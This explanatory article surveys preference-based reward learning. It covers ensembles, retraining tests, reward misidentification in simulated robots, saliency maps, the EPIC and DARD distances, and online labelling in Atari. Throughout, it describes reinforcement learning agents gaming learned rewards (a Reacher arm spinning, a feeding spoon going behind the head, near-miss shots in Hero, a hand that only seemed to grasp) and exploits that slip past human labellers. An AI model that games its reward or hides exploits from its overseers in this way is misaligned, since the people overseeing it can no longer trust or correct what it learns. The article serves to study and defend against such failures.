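Averaging works here because the models' guesses differ. Suppose five reward models all give a familiar inside cell a reward of 5, and give an unvisited outside cell rewards of 9, 2, 0, 0 and −1. A new agent trained on the first model alone would head for the outside cell, because 9 is more than 5. The average for that cell is only 2, so an agent trained on the average stays inside. If the errors are independent and equally large, averaging five models shrinks the typical error to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%,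 of its original size. The reward for familiar cells barely changes, because the models were trained on labels there and already agree.

By the same reasoning, averaging should fail when all five models make the same mistake, because the average will contain it too. The Pong volleys look like an example. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models in their standard set-up, and the early-label agents still learned not to score. Three models trained on clips without won points will all lack the same information.

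In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model per run because they had found that an ensemble slowed down reward model updates and didn't help them choose better clips to label. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether averaging would have prevented the near misses in Hero, where the new agent shot past spiders. Averaging might have helped if the mistimed reward arose by chance in one network's training. But if aiming and hitting nearly always occurred together in the labelled clips, every network could have learned the same error.

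McKinney and colleagues caution that their results may not generalize widely, because their environments and true rewards are simple. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the reward is close to a weighted sum of things the agent can observe directly. Retraining also failed in the Atari games, but they say it is unclear whether the cause was the same. They also warn that averaging and training the original agent less, which both helped in their experiments, may not be what helps on a larger scale.

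### Why a good agent is weak evidence for its reward model

The final reward model can fail to train a new agent to play well even when the original agent does, because the original agent never learned from that model alone. In the 2018 runs, it learned from 500 successive versions, and each version only had to reward something better than the agent's current play. An early version might train the agent not to miss the ball. If a later version misjudges misses, this has little effect, because the agent no longer misses.

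The reward model in the 2017 Atari experiments trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run it no longer trained on the first 2,500 of the 5,500, which covered the agent's worst play. A new agent has to get from random play to good play using only the last version of the reward model.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method produces a good agent but its reward model can't train another one, the method hasn't learned a reward function. At most, they say, it has used the reward model to help learn a policy.

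Someone who only needs the agent to work passably in its training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward model. The reward model's flaws matter more if they want to reuse it, for instance to train a different network or to use a more powerful learning algorithm. Reuse requires a higher standard, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes. The reward model should be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards good behaviour and away from bad behaviour that it hasn't tried. The paper considers this kind of inaccuracy more serious in a reward model than in a policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is still sound.

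Retraining is a direct way to check a reward model, and McKinney and colleagues want more researchers to do it, but the check is lenient. In all of these experiments, the new agents faced the same environment as the original agents, and in Half-Cheetah they also used the same learning algorithm. A reward model that passes may still have loopholes that a stronger agent would find. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work on deliberately flawed, hand-written rewards, in which larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The six Atari games in which the frozen reward model passed are therefore weaker evidence of good reward models than the three collapses are of bad ones.

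The check also needs a way to grade the new agent, which is harder for a behaviour without a score, such as the Hopper robot's backflip. The video of the original robot shows that one policy learned to flip, but leaves open whether the finished reward model could teach a second robot to do it.

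## Why can an accurate reward model reward the wrong behaviour?

Suppose a robot is learning to feed a person with a spoon. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is $-|d|$, so it is highest when the spoon reaches the mouth. In every labelled clip the robot approaches from the front, so $d$ is never negative.

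A reward model that learns $-d$ instead of $-|d|$ predicts all of these labels correctly, because the two formulas give the same number whenever $d$ is zero or more. Both give −0.5 half a metre in front of the mouth and 0 at the mouth. Half a metre behind the mouth, at $d = -0.5$, the true reward is −0.5 but the learned reward is +0.5, which is higher than the reward for a perfect feed. An agent trained on the learned reward will move the spoon past the person's face and keep going.

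Testing the model on held-back labels wouldn't reveal the error, since the test clips also show the spoon in front of the face. A million more labels on clips like these wouldn't correct it either.

In these clips, a smaller $d$ always goes with a better feed but doesn't cause it. A pattern like this, which matches the training labels but didn't produce them, is a spurious correlation. A model that relies on one shows causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call the result reward misidentification: a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. The spoon example simplifies one of their own cases.

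### Three robots that failed on accurate rewards

Tien and colleagues worked with simulated robots. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task comes with a written reward function, which the researchers used in place of human judgement to label preferences.

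They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it at six levels of randomness, from none of its actions replaced with random ones to all of them. For the largest dataset they made 324 recordings and compared each with every other, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 labels. They trained a reward model on these labels, froze it, and trained a policy on it for a million steps. They tested the reward model on 1,770 comparisons among 60 further recordings.

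| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted reward of the policy trained on it | Predicted reward of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that in all three tasks the bad policy had more predicted reward than the competent policy trained on the true reward. This rules out a failure of the reinforcement learning, which would probably have left the bad policy with less. Moving towards the competent policy would have lowered the predicted reward, so a better algorithm would not have favoured it.

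The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of an arm reaching the target, but the spinning earned the extra reward. The feeding robot brought the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The scratching robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles.

Unlike the endless Pong volleys of 2017, where the labels covered only random play, these failures occurred with recordings that included expert runs, so the reward model had plenty of examples of success.

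The way the researchers made the recordings may explain part of the high accuracy. If they spread the 324 recordings evenly over the six levels of randomness, about five in six comparisons were between recordings with different levels. A model could get many of those right by detecting how erratically the robot moves. This is an inference that Tien and colleagues did not test, but the design suggests why 97% accuracy can be easy to reach.

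More labels helped in some tasks. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 0.057 with 780 labels to 0.437 with 7,140 and 0.603 with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, it never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher, test accuracy improved from 0.939 to 0.966 and the success rate rose from 0.040 to 0.100, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Half-Cheetah was the exception, in that more labels led the reward model to favour the better policy. With 780 labels, it misidentified the reward as in the other tasks. It predicted a reward of 1,608 for the policy trained on it and 1,101 for the policy trained on the true reward, though the first policy earned less than half as much true reward. With 7,140 labels the two predicted rewards were nearly equal, and with 52,326 the reward model favoured the policy trained on the true reward by 816 to 191. The policy trained on this last reward model still ran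 badly because the reinforcement learning algorithm hadn't found a policy with much higher predicted reward, even though one existed. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement to the task being simple, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

### What makes misidentification more likely

Irrelevant inputs caused much of the problem in Reacher. The true reward depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target and on the force at the joints, but the reward model also received the joint angles, the rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these extra inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in.

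The rotation speeds show how a weak correlation can do a lot of damage. In the recordings, faster rotation was very weakly correlated with higher reward, so the model learned to add a little reward for speed. Suppose it adds 0.01 for each unit. At speeds up to 5, this adds at most 0.05, too little to change many comparisons. But the agent can choose the speed, and at 500 the model adds 5 at every step, which can outweigh everything else.

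Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the Feeding task, because the input that the reward model misused was the distance between spoon and mouth. That distance is a cause of the reward, so it could not be removed.

Mistaken labels made the problem worse. Tien and colleagues simulated judges who err more often on close comparisons, who give less weight to the early part of a recording, who skip pairs when both recordings are poor, or who answer wrongly 10% of the time. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the policies performed much worse. The judge who erred on close comparisons mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Collecting more labels from this judge seemed to hurt, even though the share of mistakes stayed the same. The harm was greatest when irrelevant inputs were also present.

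When the judge skipped pairs in which both behaviours were poor, all the labels given were correct and test accuracy was at least as high as with complete labels, but the resulting policies were far worse. This is probably because comparisons between two failures show which kinds of failure are worse, and that information is necessary for training a new policy when it strays from expert behaviour.

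Larger reward models did not reliably improve performance. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher with the largest dataset, performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 labels, larger networks did worse, as expected with so little data.

Hiding a cause of the reward had the most dramatic effect. When the reward model for Feeding received information about the food, such as how much had reached the mouth or the floor, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. When it did not, success fell to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, so results for this task vary considerably even when all causes are visible.)

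A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. It can learn to hold the spoon steady without seeing the food, as long as the reward falls when food drops. A reward model that receives no information about the food can't provide that signal, so it has to rely on whatever else correlated with success in the recordings.

Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with full information, error-free labels and no irrelevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard, so each condition matters only in combination with the others. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that without this input, the reward model instead learns simple patterns that hold throughout a recording.

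### Looking inside a learned reward

A saliency map shows which inputs a network's output depends on. For a reward model, the simplest version is the gradient, the rate at which the predicted reward changes as one input increases and the rest stay fixed. In the spoon example, the gradient of the true reward with respect to $d$ is −1 in front of the mouth and +1 behind it. The learned reward has a gradient of −1 everywhere, so someone can spot the error from the missing sign change without training a policy.

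Tien and colleagues found this pattern in their feeding robot. The gradient for the position of the spoon kept nearly the same value throughout a run, when it should have reversed as the spoon passed the mouth. In Reacher, the map showed a slight positive gradient for rotation speed. A small gradient can still have a large effect on the reward if the input varies widely, so the researchers also plotted how much each input varied during a run. Rotation speed varied enormously.

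They borrowed the gradient method from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020). Michaud and colleagues believed they were the first to apply such tools to reward models, and argued that rewards may be easier to understand than policies. For example, a passenger who can't predict a driver's turns can still predict that the car will end up at the airport.

One of their experiments used a small grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, placed at random in one of two corners. They trained the reward model on the true reward values from an expert's runs, which is easier than learning from comparisons. The model receives the screen before and after each move. To compute the reward correctly, it would have to find the goal on the first screen and check whether the agent covers it on the second. The saliency map showed that it almost ignored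 the first screen.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal is visible on the second screen and 1 if it isn't. This is always right in the expert's runs, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested the guess with screens they drew by hand. When they deleted the goal, the model gave a reward of about 1 although the agent hadn't reached a goal. When they added a second goal, it gave about 0 even when the agent reached the first. With many goals, the output became strongly negative.

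The shortcut did surprisingly little harm in a new version of the grid with a goal in each corner, where policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as those trained on the true one. The agent earned roughly 0 when it covered one goal, because the other was still visible, and slightly less than 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. The researchers point out that if the grid contained an object that destroyed the goals, an agent trained on the same reward model would go straight to it.

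They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest. The reward model there depended mostly on the score display, which both Atari teams had blacked out to prevent this. In Breakout, the model depended on the ball, because the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful. Yet when they removed the display from Seaquest, a policy trained on the resulting noisy reward still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible.

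Saliency maps can suggest what a reward model depends on, and testing the model on altered inputs can confirm it, but neither method shows how a policy trained on that model will behave. Doubling every reward changes all the outputs but not the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes may change the outputs only slightly but completely change what the policy does.

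### Close to the truth, but where?

EPIC, the distance that McKinney and colleagues used on their grid worlds, addresses this by ignoring reward differences that can't affect the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* to compare two reward functions without training a policy on either.

EPIC works in two stages. The first removes potential shaping, a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential shaping is like giving every situation a height, then rewarding the agent for climbing and penalising it for descending, so the agent gains nothing by wandering up and back down. EPIC cancels these bonuses by subtracting averages of the reward over other situations and actions.

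The second stage calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 when the rewards agree perfectly, 1 when they are exact opposites, and 0.707 when they are uncorrelated. Correlation ignores scale.

The distance depends on the coverage distribution. In the spoon example, the distance between $-d$ and $-|d|$ is 0 if every move ends in front of the mouth and 1 if every move ends behind it. Tien and colleagues therefore measured each reward model's distance from the true reward twice, first on the training data and then on the optimised policy's behaviour. The rows below are comparable only within each pair.

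| Reward model | Distance on training behaviour | Distance on the optimised policy's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Labels with errors on close comparisons | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward than the smaller one on the training data, but further from it where the policy ended up. Its distance of 0.707 there means its rewards were uncorrelated with the true ones. Mistaken labels had the same effect, but smaller. When the food was hidden, however, the reward model was already far from the true reward on the training data, so a check there would have caught the problem.

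A reward model is trained only on the recorded behaviour, and fitting that more closely may not correct its errors on the overvalued behaviour that the policy learns. *Correlated Proxies* shows the same problem with hand-written rewards. In a traffic simulation, average speed predicted commuting time well as long as the cars drove like people. Cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting.

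Gleave and colleagues proved a guarantee that makes the role of coverage explicit. Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the one that is best for the true reward $R$. It satisfies

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. $K$ is the largest factor by which either policy makes any move more often than it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the policy makes a move that never occurs in the coverage distribution, as with a robot that has its spoon behind someone's head, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee does not apply, however small the distance.

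They also built a reward, called Mirage, to demonstrate the danger. It equals the true reward everywhere in a maze except near one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random wandering and 0.00005 on an expert's runs, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. A policy trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

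In the same maze, though, a reward model trained on preference comparisons came within 0.07 of the true reward on random and mixed behaviour, and the policy trained on it averaged −5.6, close to expert level. Misidentification is a risk of learning from preferences, but it may not occur in a simple task with varied data.

EPIC has a particular weakness with learned rewards because it removes shaping by evaluating the reward on moves between arbitrary pairs of situations, many of them impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model has never been trained on such moves, so its output is arbitrary and distorts the measured distance. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to restrict the calculation to moves that are at least nearly possible,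 and it predicted policy performance better than EPIC in their experiments. *STARC* (2023) adds the theoretical objection that, for EPIC and similar measures, a small distance does not always guarantee that the regret is small relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve.

All of these distances also require a true reward to compare with, so they are no help with a task such as the backflip.

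### Two remedies that did not work

Policies may go wrong because they leave the reward model's training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for leaving it. They used a discriminator, a network trained to classify moments as coming from the training data or from a policy's behaviour, to estimate how far apart the two are. They had already used it to measure distribution shift in Feeding, where the estimate rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when they hid the food. For the penalty, they multiplied the estimate by a weight, which they varied from 0.01 to 10, and subtracted the result from the predicted reward.

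The penalty made both the behaviour and the misidentification worse. The discriminator was also frozen, so the agent now had two networks to exploit. It could raise its reward by finding behaviour that the discriminator misclassified as training data. A discriminator that has learned to recognise one strange behaviour, such as spinning, may well not recognise another.

*Correlated Proxies* reports much better results from a similar penalty. The researchers alternated between training the discriminator and the policy, so the discriminator kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour. In the traffic simulation, training without a penalty led to a true reward of about −57,400, far below the −2,280 of the ordinary driving policy it was meant to improve on. The best version of the penalty raised the true reward to −1,150. The comparison with the 2022 experiments suggests that updating the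 discriminator matters, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The penalty in *Correlated Proxies* kept the policy close to a single reasonable policy, whereas the training data in the 2022 experiments ranged from expert to completely random behaviour, so staying close to it only weakly constrains a flailing robot arm.

Tien and colleagues' other remedy was to collect new labels as the policy trained. They began with a reward model and a policy trained in the usual way. In each round they made ten recordings of the current policy, compared them with one another and with the original recordings, and added the labels to the dataset. They then continued training both networks. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

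This looks like the online updating that worked in most of the Atari games, but the outcome was different. A shortage of new labels is unlikely to be the reason. With 324 original recordings, each round adds 3,240 comparisons between old and new recordings and 45 among the new ones. Over 50 rounds, that adds about 164,000 comparisons, three times the original number. With the smaller datasets, the ratio of new labels to old ones would be even higher.

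Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and did not investigate the cause, so the following explanations are inferences. Timing may matter, because the Atari agents received labels from the start, while the robots' policies had already been optimised against a flawed reward before the first new label arrived. Both networks then continued from that point instead of starting afresh. The frequency of corrections may also matter. Ibarz and colleagues updated their reward model 500 times in a run, so an agent had less time to develop an exploit before the next update.

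The robot labels also carried less detail than the Atari labels. The Atari judges compared clips of one or two seconds, so a low rating points to something that happened in that short time. The robot labels compared whole recordings, and if a run with spinning ranks below a run without it, that label alone doesn't show which of the many differences between the runs caused the lower ranking. Finally, new labels can't supply an input that the reward model lacks or make a complicated rule easy to learn, and Itch Scratching failed even under ideal conditions.

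How the reward model fits a new label may also matter. Suppose a judge prefers the spoon at the mouth to the spoon behind the head. The model can fit this label by raising the reward at the mouth or by lowering it behind the head, but only lowering it is sure to discourage the agent from going further back. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a network to add corrections to a flawed hand-written reward. In each round they compare runs of the policy that exploits the current reward with runs of a safe reference policy. Their loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected run, and it leaves the original reward unchanged wherever that reward already ranks the runs as the judge does.

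On a set of reward-hacking tasks that includes the traffic simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer labels. This is a more favourable case than the 2022 experiment because a hand-written reward is often wrong about only a few things, which leaves less to correct. The method also needs a reference policy to compare with.

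### When the data are fixed

In offline preference learning, researchers can't collect new behaviour and have to learn the reward from existing recordings. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks to study causal confusion in this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is as good a sign of success as being at the goal. A reward model that relies on the water will reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

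The researchers limited poor runs to at most a tenth of each dataset, reasoning that people avoid collecting costly failures. This limit removes many recordings that could distinguish between the two explanations, such as one where the agent stops in the wrong place. In one task, obstacles appear at random and sometimes force the agent to stop early, which makes the reward model more likely to learn that calm water isn't the goal.

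Their method, IMPEC, is designed to get more information from each question. It keeps a ranked list of recordings and repeatedly picks the one whose place in the list would reveal most about the reward. Once a judge has placed that recording, the method can infer many other labels without further questions, since a recording that beats the third on the list must also beat the fourth. In a test with 25 runs, the standard approach failed six times and IMPEC twice. With so few runs the difference could be chance (p = 0.08), and Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as not particularly strong.

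More data also helped the standard approach, but slowly. Some runs still failed with 900 labelled pairs. The variation between runs fell to IMPEC's level only at 1,500 pairs, while IMPEC used 300 questions in total.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a cleaner test with a simulated robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour. If that colour is red, the labels fit "choose the red cube" as well as "choose the larger cube". When the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of a standard reward model in the picking task fell from 0.98 to 0.54, little better than guessing. When the model worked from camera images, its accuracy in the pulling task fell from 1.00 to 0.05, so it chose the wrong cube almost every time. In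 the pushing task without images, however, accuracy stayed at 0.99.

Adding more of the same data helped little. Ten times as many labels raised the accuracy of a model trained on two of the tasks only from 0.57 to 0.69 on picking with swapped colours. Accuracy improved more when Hwang and colleagues varied the training data. They trained one image-based model on four tasks, with a larger red cube in two and a larger blue cube in the others, and accuracy on pulling with swapped colours rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

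Their main proposal is to ask judges for a reason along with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space. The method splits each clip's representation into a part along this direction and a remainder. It trains the part along the direction to account for the label, and pushes the two clips' remainders towards equal reward. The remainder can still contain information about colour, but colour can no longer explain why the judge preferred one clip.

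When labels came with reasons, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours reached 0.82 with 1,000 labels and 0.91 with 2,000. It was still 0.78 when only a quarter of the labels had a reason. However, programs generated all the labels and reasons, and the reasons were always true. People may give vague reasons or leave out what decided their choice.

In a second set of robot tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data and the success of policies trained with that model. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy was misleading because the test recordings came from the same source as the training recordings. Test accuracy becomes informative when the test includes cases where the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer, but someone has to anticipate those shortcuts to include such cases.

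Failures are a natural source of such cases, but they are hard to collect on a physical robot. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam and M. (2026) compare four ways of getting them for five real manipulation tasks: guiding the robot's arm by hand, recording a trained policy's mistakes, filming people, and simulating the scene. They ask whether many easy-to-collect failures can replace a few real ones.

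## Does labelling during training stop the exploits?

In a simulator, failures are easy to collect. When an agent exploits its reward model, its recordings fill with the behaviour that the model overvalues. If a judge is still labelling clips from those recordings, some of the labels will correct the model. Ibarz and colleagues credit this process with limiting exploits in their Atari runs.

### How a repair works

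In Hero, a frozen reward model gave the agent reward for shots that just missed a spider. Suppose the same error appears during online updating. Near misses earn predicted reward, so the agent fires more of them. At the end of the round, the program draws clips at random from the agent's latest play, and some show near misses. Suppose the reward model gives one of these clips a total of 3 and a clip in which the agent kills a spider a total of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability that the judge will prefer the near miss is 0.88. The judge picks the kill, so the loss on this label is large, and training shrinks the gap between the two totals and then reverses it.

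Pairs without a kill can help too. If one clip shows a near miss and the other aimless flying, the oracle reports a tie because neither scores. Training on that tie pushes the two clips' predicted totals together and removes the near miss's advantage.

After each round, the 2018 reward model trained on 100,000 pairs drawn at random from the stored labels, so even late in a run, a label in the training set came up more than a dozen times before the agent resumed play. The correction also applied to the agent's past experience, because the learning algorithm trained on a store of the agent's last million steps and recomputed each step's reward using the current reward model. Once near misses scored less, the stored ones lost value too, and the policy shifted to whatever now scored best. That might be killing spiders, or it might be another exploit, in which case the cycle starts again.

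Ibarz and colleagues compare labelling during training to adversarial training, in which researchers create inputs that fool a network and then train the network on them with the correct answers. Here the policy creates the misleading inputs. A researcher who alters a few pixels in a picture of a cat already knows the correct answer, but an annotator has to judge a misleading clip. Labels can also correct an exploit only after the policy has started using it, because no clip shows the exploit before then.

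The delay was visible in some runs with online updating, where the game score dropped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models and concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

The comparison behind this claim is good, because the three games that collapsed with a frozen reward model had not collapsed while the labels kept coming. But agents can avoid a collapse and still learn poorly. In Private Eye, agents that received labels throughout training did much worse than agents that only imitated the expert, unless they also received automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above their own. The claim also doesn't extend to every task, since the simulated robots that performed poorly still did so after 50 rounds of relabelling.

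### When the labels arrive

Both Atari teams collected 500 labels before the agent began to learn from predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues then made 200 passes over these labels to train the reward model, because an agent that starts with an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy that it can't unlearn. After that, new labels arrived less and less often.

In 2018, the full schedule spread 6,300 further labels over 50 million steps. If $T$ is the number of steps so far, in millions, the rate was roughly proportional to

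$$\frac{5}{T+5}$$

The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to one eleventh by the end. Adding it up between any two points $a$ and $b$ gives the number of labels in that stretch:

$$N(a,b) = 6300 \times \frac{\ln\frac{b+5}{a+5}}{\ln 11}$$

| Steps (millions) | Labels | Labels per round of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1,820 | 36 |
| 5–10 | 1,070 | 21 |
| 10–20 | 1,340 | 13 |
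| 20–30 | 880 | 9 |
| 30–45 | 940 | 6 |
| 45–50 | 250 | 5 |

Labels are therefore scarcest when the policy has had the most practice and is probably best able to exploit an error. The five pairs labelled in the last round make ten clips, which cover 250 of that round's 100,000 steps. If an exploit takes up 1% of play, the chance that at least one of the ten clips shows it is only about 10%. In the first round, with about 105 clips, the chance is 65%. An exploit would have to take up 10% of play to have the same chance of appearing in the last round's clips.

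An exploit that takes up 1% of play would reach a judge after about ten rounds on average, or a million steps, and sooner if it spreads. Ibarz and colleagues likewise assume that judges can label exploits once these exploits "feature significantly" in the policy. A rare exploit usually does little damage, but a robot that occasionally does something dangerous is an exception.

Human judges added a further delay. Their labels came in batches six hours apart, so the agent could train on an exploit for around 1.2 million steps before anyone could reject it.

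Old labels can also slow a repair by outnumbering the new ones. The 2018 reward model kept every label, and the 250 from the last 5 million steps made up less than 4% of the total. The 2017 rule of training only on the latest 3,000 labels would raise that share to about 7% if labels arrived on the same schedule. But new labels were so sparse that the latest 3,000 at the end of a run still went back to around step 8 million. Discarding old labels also means that an early exploit can return once the labels that corrected it are gone.

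### Would more labels be affordable?

The 2017 estimate of $36 for labour was based on 5,000 labels taking about five hours at the US minimum wage. The $25 for computing covered about a day on a rented machine that cost $700 a month. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, since computing already cost nearly as much as labour.

More labels would have been affordable. If the 2018 experiments had kept their initial labelling rate for the whole run, they would have needed about 26,000 labels during training instead of 6,300. At 750 labels an hour, that is 35 hours of work, or about $250 at the 2017 wage.

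The contractors' availability may have been a bigger obstacle than their cost. If twelve rounds took six hours, all 500 took about ten days of round-the-clock training, and contractors had to return about forty times to provide new labels, even if each session was short.

### Which clips to label

A judge's labels are more useful if the program picks informative clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. Their program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the judge's choice, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, it would favor a pair if the models gave the first clip a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being chosen over a pair if all three gave it 0.6.

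Christiano and colleagues requested labels for the pairs of clips on which their ensemble of reward predictors disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it performed worse than random selection. Ibarz and colleagues selected pairs at random instead.

Selecting clips by disagreement can fail partly because it may pick clips that are no longer relevant to the policy. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared the situations the current policy visited with the clips sent to the judge. Common selection methods often picked clips from situations the policy was unlikely to meet, so the labels did little to help it learn. The 2018 method largely avoided this problem because it drew clips only from the latest round of play.

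Choosing pairs by disagreement also works poorly for finding errors that all the models share. If all three models give a near miss a 0.95 chance of beating a kill, they agree, and the program does not select the pair that most needs a judge's label. Random choice gives that pair the same chance as any other. This is an inference from the selection rule, not a measured result.

### What the labels can miss

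A judge of Atari clips sees about 1.7 seconds of play and can only reject what happens in that time. A clip from an endless Pong volley shows a competent return, but not that the volley never ends, which is the fault. The instructions also told contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. A judge would still prefer a clip in which the agent wins a point, but an agent that only rallies produces no such clips.

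Longer clips would show more of these patterns. Christiano and colleagues found them more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, judges spent much of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip. This used the judges' time well, but it wasn't designed to catch exploits that unfold slowly.

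Labelling also can't repair an exploit that the judge approves of, like the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

Even a correct repair can disrupt training, because it changes the reward while the agent is learning. On the robotics tasks, training on learned rewards was less stable than training on the true reward, although average performance was similar. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust a bonus for varied actions, since their algorithm could otherwise explore too little when the reward changed. Ibarz and colleagues limited the disruption by keeping the reward model fixed within each round. When they tried sharing weights between the reward model and the policy, training became unstable.

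Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a clearer case of instability in a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes and earns true reward only on its first visit to each one. Their baseline was a version of the 2017 method that learns the reward from scratch and compares whole 100-step runs. After about 1,800 labels, the reward model had learned to reward every visit to a tomato, because the labelled runs with more visits had always been better. The policy then stayed at one tomato. Its performance improved with later labels, but rose and fell repeatedly along the way.

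This seems to contradict the Atari finding, but the training procedure was a harder test of the reward model. In each round, a new policy started from random weights and trained on a fixed reward before the next labels arrived, whereas the Atari agents kept their policies between rounds. The reward model therefore had to guide an untrained policy through the whole task every time, much as in the retraining tests with frozen models.

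### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

Online updating can't correct an exploit until the policy has used it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that looks for exploits before the agent acts. ReQueST first trains a model of the environment to predict the result of each action, then uses it to create imagined behaviour for a user to label as good, neutral or unsafe.

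The method searches for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which is where an exploit would be;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- behaviour on which several reward models disagree;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

For each kind, the search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the imagined behaviour, $J$ measures how well it fits the chosen kind of behaviour, and $p$ is its probability under the environment model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the behaviour realistic, while $\lambda = 0$ lets the search produce behaviour that could never happen.

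In one test, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started in the lower left during training but in the upper right, near the trap, during testing. The initial demonstrations ran up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model predicted even higher reward further in that direction. The first searches for high predicted reward therefore landed in the upper right corner. A simulated user labelled that corner neutral, which corrected the error before the agent had acted on it.

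The final reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that used labels only for behaviour in the training environment never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

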